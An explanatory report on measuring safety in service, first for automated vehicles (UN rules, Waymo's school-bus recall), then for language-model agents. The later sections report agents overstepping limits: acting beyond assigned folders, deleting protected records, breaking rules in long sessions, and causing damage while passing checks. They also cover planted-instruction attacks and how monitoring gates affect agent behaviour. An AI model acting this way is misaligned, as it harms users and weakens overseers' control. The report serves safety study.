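Operators keep measuring once a controller is in service and use the results to test the claims in its safety case. Without these measurements, the first sign that a sensor falls short of its specification on real roads may be a car that brakes too late. Engineers call a quantity tracked to test these claims a safety performance indicator. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026), a paper on automated vehicles, repeats earlier advice to attach indicators to the claims, so that the operator can tell when an assumption behind a claim no longer holds.

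### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators measure harm that has already happened, such as crashes and injuries. Problems usually show up much sooner in leading indicators, which measure events that tend to come before harm, such as near misses or deviations from a behavioural limit.

The hypothetical fleet of 100 shuttles runs 365,000 hours a year. If it killed pedestrians at ten times the rate its safety case allows, there would still be only about one death every seven years. The learned controller is allowed about three deviations a month. At ten times that rate, the log would show about seven in the first week.

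A single death would still be strong evidence against the safety case. For a fleet exactly at its limit, the chance of a death in the first year is about 1 in 70, so the operator could hardly blame bad luck without looking for a cause.

A leading indicator is useful only while it predicts harm. An update that halved the shuttles' deviations but moved the remaining ones to crowded crossings would improve the indicator and could make the streets more dangerous. TRL, a British transport research company, argues in *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* that a single measure based on traffic safety statistics is not enough and that regulators need both leading and lagging indicators.

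### What a good indicator score means

In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two possible leading indicators to the UN group that drafts rules for automated driving. The indicators were distance headway, which is the gap to the vehicle in front, and time to collision, which is that gap divided by the closing speed. The data came from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary people's driving, and included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

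The Commission used the area under the curve to measure how well each indicator distinguished crashes from normal driving. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on the indicator than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. An indicator that is no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Distance headway scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832.

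These are respectable scores, and they justify further work on both indicators. With so many crashes in the data, headway probably does outperform time to collision for these drivers. But an operator can't use the area under the curve to set a threshold, and it doesn't reflect how rare crashes are. Suppose each indicator's values follow bell curves of equal width for crashes and for normal driving. A threshold that flags 80% of crashes would also flag 20% of normal driving if it used headway, and 30% if it used time to collision. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, only about one headway flag in 2,500 would be for a crash.

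Part of the result may also arise because a car about to hit the one in front necessarily has a small gap. A measurement taken half a second before impact would therefore mostly confirm the crash. One taken ten seconds earlier would be much more useful as a warning.

The scores also come from human drivers, and a driverless car that reacts faster may be able to follow more closely at the same risk. To use headway as evidence about a fleet, someone would have to show that fleets or software releases with more short gaps later have more crashes. Neither indicator would have flagged a car that drove past a stopped school bus on an empty road, because nothing was in front of the car.

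### From a count to a decision

An operator has to decide in advance how many deviations will lead to action. The table shows an invented rule for the shuttle fleet, which runs about 30,000 hours a month. The probabilities assume that deviations happen independently.

| Deviations in a month | Action | Chance per month if the fleet is exactly at its limit | Chance per month at three times the limit |
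|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | Investigate | 3.4% | 79% |
| 10 or more | Keep shuttles off the busiest streets | 0.1% | 41% |
| 15 or more | Withdraw the fleet | Under one in a million | 4% |

A fleet exactly at its limit would have about a one in three chance of at least one needless investigation in a year. That is tolerable, because an investigation costs much less than a withdrawal. But a fleet at three times the accepted rate would reach the withdrawal level only about once in two years, so the operator also needs a rule for what to do if investigations keep finding nothing and the count stays high.

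A fleet can also get worse without reaching any of these levels. Suppose the shuttles have averaged 0.3 deviations a month, a tenth of what the safety case allows. Three in one month would be within the acceptance threshold, but the chance of three or more at the old rate is only about 0.4%, so something has probably changed. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls for this kind of early warning, which would show when a system no longer responds as it did when it passed its pre-approval assessment.

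Once engineers know the cause of a deviation and expect it to recur, the operator should act on it rather than keep counting cases. For example, if a software fault makes the shuttle misjudge pedestrians with umbrellas, the operator has no reason to wait for the seventh case.

The company usually finds out about anomalous behaviour first, and it loses money if the vehicles stop. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework* proposes that the operator write its monitoring duties into a safety case for the particular deployment, and that the manufacturer and operator then look for unsafe events. The Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain, recommended that ministers set the safety standard and that a separate regulator check performance in use.

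In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the regulator's main power applies after certification. Congress has told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to protect the public from unreasonable risks, and NHTSA (2016) considers these to include risks that "may be emerging or contingent". It can therefore act on a pattern of deviations before anybody is hurt. A company and a regulator are likely to disagree about when a pattern justifies action, particularly if nobody specified a trigger before the vehicles entered service.

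### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum approved the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two sets because countries cooperate on vehicle rules under two treaties. Both sets have much the same safety requirements, but their legal force differs.

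Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States. Each country decides through its own legal process whether and how to adopt it, and may set stricter rules. According to the American law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until the end of July 2027.

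UN Regulation 185 is a draft regulation under a 1958 treaty by which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. It will not apply in countries that object or give notice that they won't apply it from that date. UN News reported in June, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

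Neither set of requirements contains a numerical limit on crashes or deviations. The requirements are general. For example, "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system and present a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News, the vehicle must also drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties and on reporting from service than on strict tests with pass marks.

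This approach prevents a manufacturer from passing simply by preparing its software for a known set of tests, and the same rules can cover both a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry. But two authorities may read the same safety case and reach different conclusions, and a company that fails has no clear threshold to dispute. US law, by contrast, requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. Because this approach has no fixed pass mark, records from vehicles in service become the main independent check on the safety case.

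### What manufacturers must report

Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report "critical and significant occurrences" to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Vehicles must also carry a data store that records their safety-related performance. Short-term reports cover particular occurrences, and periodic reports cover longer stretches of service. Draft guidance contains templates for both types of report and thresholds that define a critical occurrence. GlobalAutoRegs lists the templates among the topics the drafters had settled by spring 2026.

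Some gaps remained. In April the drafters were still working on examples of reportable events outside a vehicle's operating conditions. Remote assistance was on a list of subjects that the original rules did not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The omission matters for the school-bus case because a remote assistant's wrong answer led to the illegal pass in Austin in January.

In October 2026 Japan asked the drafting group to consider "end-to-end" learned controllers, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the car's movements. Japan's paper mentions the difficulty of understanding how such a model decides, reproducing its behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. A manufacturer can report a deviation without knowing its cause, but it can't easily show that retraining the model has removed the problem except by testing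 many similar situations.

The European Union's own approval rules for driverless vehicles already require manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use. In March 2026 the European Commission adapted several definitions in these rules to the developing UN framework. But in April safety assessment of vehicles in use was still at the conceptual stage, according to Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which describes an EU-funded project to build a monitoring system.

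### When a performance issue becomes an unreasonable risk

Crashes are fairly easy to recognise, but the guidance to the UN rules also has to explain when a vehicle's performance poses an unreasonable risk without a crash. The drafters received competing proposals for this passage in 2026.

In May, the engineering association SAE proposed that a performance issue should count only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows an unreasonable risk within the declared operating conditions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) adds that the draft's list of warning signs would become examples to consider, and that a sign on the list would not necessarily amount to an unreasonable risk. This is partly sensible, since a car that hesitates for a second at a green light once a week poses little danger. But the definition is circular, because it explains an unreasonable risk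 as an issue that presents one. It also gives no frequency or severity at which a risk becomes unreasonable, so two manufacturers with identical records could reach opposite conclusions.

A later proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises, would cover deviations, degradations and limitations triggered by events that pose an unreasonable risk, or that go "beyond expected variability or acceptable degradation". It would delete two warning signs from the draft: an identified reduction in safety margins, and exceeding an overall threshold for exposure to hazards. It would also weaken several verbs, changing evidence that "suggests" a risk to evidence that "could suggest" one.

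The two changes work in opposite directions. A threshold for exposure to hazards is the sign a regulator could most easily compare with a number. Many leading indicators measure a shrinking safety margin, for example when shuttles still stop in time but with a little less room each month. Without these signs in the text, a manufacturer could more easily argue that nothing reportable had happened.

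The phrase about expected variability could make some of those cases reportable again. The shuttle fleet that went from 0.3 deviations a month to three would still be within its acceptance threshold, so an analysis of frequency and severity might show nothing unreasonable. But the change is well beyond the fleet's normal variation, so it would count under the later wording. This only works if the manufacturer states beforehand how much variation it expects, and a manufacturer that declares a wide enough range will seldom have anything to report.

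The latest version of the guidance, dated 13 November 2026, went to the UN forum's session that month as an informal document. Its subjects include the structure of safety cases and monitoring after deployment. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the definition of a performance issue could still change. The guidance is meant to explain the regulations without adding obligations, so even a strict definition would influence how authorities read a safety case but would not bind them.

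### Waymo and the school buses

The school-bus case shows how slowly the question can be settled under the American system.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after a video from Atlanta shows a Waymo car going round a stopped bus |
| 17 November 2025 | Waymo finishes installing a software fix on all affected cars |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin's school district has counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year |
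| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a "recall query" into 2,895 cars |

The recall came more than three weeks after the fix because an American recall formally declares a defect, and the cars received the new software without visiting a garage. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, gives the number of recalled cars. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports six illegal passes in Atlanta and says the new query covers nearly three quarters of Waymo's cars.

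Waymo's good crash record did not reveal this problem, and the company knew of no collisions from it when it filed the recall. This would be expected even if the behaviour was dangerous. In the invented example, one deviation in 5,000 led to a collision with a child. At that rate, the 25 passes in Austin and Atlanta would have had about a 99.5% chance of causing no collision.

A good average crash record was no reason to leave the fault alone, because Waymo had a specific cause and a possible remedy, and the next illegal pass was predictable. The crash record matters more for deciding how strongly to respond. Withdrawing every car would have sent many passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often. Keeping the cars off the road during the school run, as the district wanted, would have given up much less of that safety benefit. Waymo refused even this restriction, and the two sides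 had no agreed number of illegal passes that would trigger it.

The new query is meant to establish whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents came after the fix but has not published the total. As Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes, the query is not a finding. It could conclude that the fix worked and the cars still pass buses for other reasons. The January pass had a different immediate cause from the fault in the recall. A recall addresses a defect, but children at the stop are exposed to illegal passes whatever the cause, so an indicator for this claim should count every illegal pass.

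Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, which is mildly encouraging. But a citation requires somebody to record a car passing a stopped bus and the police to act on it, and schools were closed for part of that time. The figure also doesn't include how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, similarly criticise public crash reports on driverless cars for not including how far the cars drove.

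### The EU AI Act

Europe also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, says that the Act classifies many components of driverless cars as high-risk systems. It says the Act mainly covers risk management, technical documentation, logging, human oversight and monitoring after the product is on the market. That classification is doubtful, because the EU approves road vehicles under separate legislation.

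For a learned controller in the high-risk class, most of these duties fit the methods of a safety case. Logging provides the counts of deviations, and monitoring compares them with the manufacturer's claims. Risk management has to deal with the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all precautions. The survey's list of duties doesn't include a numerical acceptance threshold, so a manufacturer would still have to find and defend one.

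Human oversight is the hardest duty to apply to a controller that acts 20 times a second, because nobody can approve each action. A person can realistically decide where and when the machine may run, respond to alarms and stop it. This oversight can also fail, as the January school-bus pass showed.

### Under-reporting and narrow definitions

Monitoring after deployment depends on operators reporting deviations, and an operator that looks hard for them will appear worse than one that doesn't. Suppose one operator has 10 deviations and reports nine, while another has 20 and reports eight. The second looks slightly safer, although it had twice as many. If the authority responds to the counts alone, it will first investigate the operator that reported more fully.

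A narrow definition can have the same effect even if nobody hides anything. The UN rules tie some reporting thresholds to the vehicle's crash recorder, which can start recording when speed changes suddenly. For heavy vehicles, the relevant regulation gives no representative figure for that change. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance that would allow, but not require, manufacturers to choose their own trigger for a critical occurrence, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

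If a 12-tonne bus hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 30 km/h and the two move on together, the bus slows by only about 0.2 km/h. A trigger set at a speed change of 5 km/h would miss this collision, which could easily kill the pedestrian. Industry groups fairly objected that a trigger based on sudden braking would fill the recorder with events that aren't crashes. Heavy vehicles therefore need a separate trigger for contact with a person, since a more sensitive speed trigger would not be enough on its own.

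A proposal from May 2026 would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence but allow them to close one without carrying out all the corrective actions they had identified, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Manufacturers need some of this freedom, because fixing a trivial problem can introduce a worse one. But an authority should still be able to see which actions a manufacturer left out and why, since it may otherwise assume that a closed case means the fault was repaired.

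The best protection is a count that the company doesn't control. Cameras on school buses are one source, and comparing them with the company's log gives an estimate of what both missed. If the cameras record A illegal passes, the log contains B, and C appear in both, the estimated total is

A × B / C.

With 20 passes on camera, 15 in the log and 12 in both, the estimated total is 25, so the log contains only about 60% of the passes. The method assumes that the cameras and the log miss passes independently. If both tend to miss the same ones, for example in heavy rain, the true total is higher.

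Outside checks also make honest reporting cheaper than concealment. Suppose each reported deviation costs a company £100,000 in investigations and bad publicity, and outsiders discover one in ten of the deviations it conceals. The fine for concealment would have to exceed £1 million to make reporting cheaper. If cameras raised the share discovered to one in two, a fine of just over £200,000 would be enough.

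## Thresholds for language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when other software lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending email. Like any learned controller, it works in a closed loop, because each command changes what it reads next. But its actions have no physical force to measure, and an action that takes a few milliseconds can have effects that last for years.

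Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy its customer database. The agent may delete duplicate records, but it must ask before deleting any record with an unpaid invoice. Deleting such a record without asking is a deviation.

A language-model agent's deviations can be easier to detect than a robot's, because a program can check every command. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) defines "probing" as acting beyond the folder assigned for a task, and scores it with fixed rules. A second language model's independent ratings matched the rules on 98.4% of the same tasks, and a human reviewer agreed on all 50 tasks in a random sample. Such rules suit limits that a program can check, but other decisions, such as whether two customers are the same person, may still need human judgement.

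### Tasks, actions or hours

Suppose the agent makes four of these deletions in a month. The company could report any of the rates below.

| Unit of exposure | Amount in the month | Rate | What could change the rate without changing the agent's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of running | 200 | 0.02 per hour | A faster model |
| Task | 1,000 | 0.4% | Longer tasks |
| Action | 20,000 | 0.02% | Splitting the same work into more commands |
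| Duplicate with an unpaid invoice | 400 | 1% | A different mix of easy and hard cases |

An hourly rate suits a shuttle but is a poor measure for software, because a model that runs twice as fast would have twice the rate while making the same mistakes on the same records. The rate per opportunity is best for comparing two versions of the agent, as it was for robots that faced different numbers of risky situations. The company also needs the number of wrong deletions per month, because that determines how many customers the deletions affect.

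Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, also count opportunities. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity is at least ε whenever none has happened so far, the chance of at least one in n opportunities is at least

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 1% chance of deleting each protected record it handles, it has at least a 63% chance of deleting one or more of the first 100. This holds even if the deletions aren't independent, as long as the chance of deleting the next record, given that none has been deleted so far, never falls below 1%.

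The chance that an agent breaks a rule may also depend on how long ago it received the rule. Shen and colleagues gave agents a safety rule, such as asking before deleting email, and had them resume the task after a long, harmless conversation. GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs, compared with 1.0% when the new request repeated the rule. A company that tests its agent only in short sessions could therefore greatly underestimate how often it breaks rules in long ones.

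An agent can also look safe because it never encountered the hazard. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), researchers planted instructions in material that agents might read while they worked. The agents read them in 53% of runs. The unwanted behaviour occurred in 20% of those runs and in 0.2% of the others, or about 11% of all runs.

Like a robot arm, an agent can finish its task and still do damage. On one office task in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent passed the task's check in all 32 runs but caused damage in four. A single trial would have missed the damage seven times out of eight. Several other tasks had no damage in eight runs, which is still compatible with a damage rate of up to 37%.

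### When a deletion ends

An agent can delete a record almost instantly, so the usual measures of duration would make the loss of a whole database look trivial. A more useful measure is the time from the deletion until somebody restores the record. If the agent deletes 40 customer records at 9 a.m. and staff restore them at 4 p.m., the company has been without them for seven hours, or 280 record-hours. Other effects can outlast the repair. For example, the company may have closed some of those customers' accounts at noon because it could no longer find their records.

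If nobody can restore the records, the deviation never ends, and the only useful question is whether it happens. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) treats every unsafe state as permanent and calculates the probability of entering one within a fixed number of steps. Shen and colleagues similarly count a run as unsafe if any action breaks the rule, even if the agent later repairs the result.

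*AIR* (2026), a paper on responding to agents' mistakes, instead measures how often the response restores a safe and recoverable environment. A company needs both kinds of measure, because if it left every repaired deletion out of its count, an agent that relied on good backups would look as careful as one that asked before deleting.

### Severity without a physical scale

Language-model agents have no equivalent of a robot arm's peak force, so many evaluations ask people or language models to grade severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity, and rates mistakes on test or temporary data as less severe. The formula is the same as for physical harm, but the result depends on what the grades mean.

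Suppose agent A breaks a rule in 4% of tasks and agent B in 0.5%, and graders give these violations an average severity of 0.1 for A and 0.7 for B. Multiplying frequency by severity gives risk scores of 0.0040 for A and 0.0035 for B, so B looks slightly safer. If the graders had given B's violations an average of 0.9, B would look slightly more dangerous. But if each of A's violations takes ten minutes to put right and each of B's takes 80 hours, B requires 60 times as much repair work per task. Hours of repair, money lost or people affected are therefore better units than a grade wherever a company can estimate them. Permanent losses need their own acceptance threshold because repair work cannot undo them.

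Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-EVAL*, divide the severity of a scenario into six dimensions. For the database agent, these would be:

- how harmful the deletion itself is;
- how many records it affects;
- how vulnerable the customers are;
- how many other systems use the records;
- whether anybody can review the deletion before it happens;
- whether anybody can reverse it.

One study took 157 recorded runs in which a risk arose during ordinary use, and created new versions by changing one dimension at a time. Each of 20 models received the record up to a critical moment and wrote the next action. The five leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of the versions where the agent could safely do what the user wanted, and in 27–40% of those where it could not.

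Unsafe actions did not become consistently more or less common as scenarios became more severe. Among scenarios with no safe way to comply, the average unsafe rate was 60% after changes to oversight, 57% after changes to scale, 41% after changes to the target's vulnerability and 38% after changes to the harm itself. These averages come from different sets of scenarios, so some sets may have been harder from the start.

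Comparing each changed scenario with its original is more informative. When Shang and colleagues removed oversight, 45 of 86 previously safe responses (52%) became unsafe. When they increased the scale, only 14 of 78 (18%) did, so most of the high unsafe rate in the larger-scale scenarios probably came from scenarios that the models already handled badly. Some responses might also have changed if the same scenario had simply been repeated, and these figures leave out responses that changed from unsafe to safe.

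The oversight result needs careful interpretation because the revised scenario removed the models' chance to check with the user but also gave them a form of permission. In the original version, eight of nine models held back from sending a customer file to an outside agency. In the revised version, the user approved sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and was then unavailable, and all nine sent the file. People could reasonably disagree about how unsafe it was to obey.

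These percentages are not rates for agents in service, because the scenarios are deliberately risky, the test covers only the next decision, and the language models that judged safety agreed with human reviewers in only 79% of a sample of 84 cases. But they show that a rate measured with a confirmation step may not hold without one. A company that removes the step should test the agent again. It should also count review only once, either as lower severity or as part of a monitor's catch rate.

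### Estimating a new alarm threshold from old logs

A company may want to know what a stricter alarm threshold would do before adopting it. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works this out partly from existing logs. In its set-up, a monitor scores each command, and a gate either stops the run or refuses the command when the score is too high. If a logged run has scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, a gate with a threshold of 0.94 would have acted before the third command.

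Replaying the log sorts the runs into three groups. In some, the new gate never acts, so the logged outcome stands. In others it stops the run, which then keeps any harm done so far and adds none. In the rest it refuses a command and lets the agent try something else, which no log recorded without the gate can contain. The probability of harm under the new gate is therefore

P(harm, gate never acts) + P(harm before a stop) + P(harm, agent continues after a refusal).

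For the third term, the company must rerun the agent from a saved copy of its workspace or accept a wide range of possible values.

Zhao and colleagues tested this mainly with agents working in a sandbox, where harm meant breaking one of its rules. For a gate that stopped runs, replay predicted harm in 3.9% of runs, and live tests gave 3.0%. This is a reasonable match, although the permitted error of three percentage points was almost as large as the harm rate. For one gate that refused commands, a log of 7,200 runs showed only that harm would lie between 10% and 45%. Rerunning the affected part of the log gave 15.8%, close to the live result of 16.5%. With an acceptance threshold of 25%, the reruns were enough to decide whether to approve the gate, but the log alone was not.

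The log must also record when harm occurred. In one set of 300 runs, the upper bound on the rate of harm with a stopping gate was 6.4% when the timing was known. Without the timing, nobody could tell whether harm came before or after the stop, and the bound rose to 15.9%. A company with a 10% limit would have failed to meet it only because its log omitted the timing.

Replay relies on the agent behaving the same whether or not it expects the gate. To test this, Zhao and colleagues ran the same 400 tasks with no gate, with an unannounced stopping gate and with one mentioned in the agent's instructions. The unannounced gate stopped 153 runs and the announced one stopped 181. Replay had predicted about 152. Harm occurred in 10 runs in each group, so the announcement led to 28 more stopped runs with no measured reduction in harm, though these counts are too small to rule out a modest change.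 The test also doesn't show that the agent anticipated the gate, since any other change to its instructions might have had a similar effect.

An alarm threshold chosen from logs recorded without a gate may therefore trigger too many or too few interventions. In this test, a company that expected to stop 38% of runs would have stopped 45%. The conformal method for setting thresholds has the same weakness. A company should calibrate the threshold with the instructions the agent will have in service, then check a sample of live runs.

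Replacing an agent's model can make the old log almost useless for replay. When Zhao and colleagues switched to a larger model, the agent reproduced none of 99 logged runs.

### Limiting the chance of leaving a safe region

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose an acceptance threshold for agents that trade or handle money. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They describe a safe region S by setting a limit on each of several quantities. For a trading agent these might be its exposure, its leverage and its value at risk. If τ is the first time any quantity passes its limit, the agent is acceptable when

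P(τ ≤ T) ≤ ε.

The limits on the quantities are behavioural limits, and ε is the acceptance threshold for a period of length T. The proposal also has an alarm threshold, the estimated probability of misbehaviour at which a monitor intervenes.

The period matters as much as the percentage, because a 1% chance of leaving the region each day becomes a 92% chance of leaving it at least once over 250 independent trading days. The rule also treats all exits alike, so a bank would need separate limits on their depth and duration.

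When a problem develops gradually, the monitor must detect it and respond before the agent reaches a limit. If a trading position is $20 million below its limit and grows by $4 million an hour, detection and response together must take less than five hours. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this kind of monitoring cannot help with sudden, irreversible events, such as a completed payment to the wrong account. If such events occur at a rate of Λ per hour, the chance of at least one in T hours is 1 − e^(−ΛT). At one event per 10,000 hours, the chance is 9.5% over 1,000 hours, so the agent could not meet a 1% threshold for that period however good its monitor was.

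This conclusion follows from their assumption that review cannot stop the irreversible action, although a person who had to approve every payment could. A control must therefore act before such an event, for example through a hard limit on the size of a trade. The database company could likewise let the agent move records to a recoverable folder but not delete them permanently. The numbers in the proposal are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee regard fitting them to real systems as the main unsolved problem.

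A change in market conditions can also make earlier evidence about an agent irrelevant, even if the agent has not changed. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes reducing an agent's authority when this happens. A trading agent evaluated only in calm markets might have to seek human approval during a crash.

### What AI companies have committed to

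The frontier safety frameworks that AI companies publish mostly set thresholds on a model's capabilities, whereas the thresholds above concern what an agent does and how often. Any useful database agent is capable of deleting every record, so a capability test would reveal little about how often it deletes the wrong ones. Capability thresholds are more useful when a single event could be catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon, because nobody can wait to measure how often it happens. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place.

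*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 risk-management criteria. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company stated a risk tolerance that combined probability with severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of this it would accept. xAI set a severity threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. These figures define how bad an outcome must be to count, but an acceptance threshold must also state how often such an outcome would be tolerated.

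The indicators were usually vague too. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds on risk, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much was meaningful. OpenAI was more specific about AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scored above 10% for numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that may get through. Companies could base these thresholds on measured behaviour, because they can count how often a safeguard fails. None of the companies showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance.

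Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, not what companies do in practice, and the scores involve judgement, so a low score does not show that a company's models are dangerous. Some companies may have avoided numbers because nobody can yet estimate these risks well. But without a number or another clear test, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has crossed its own threshold. The scores apply to the frameworks as they stood in late 2025, and current versions may be stronger or weaker. Stelling and colleagues found that earlier revisions had sometimes weakened commitments without a clear justification.
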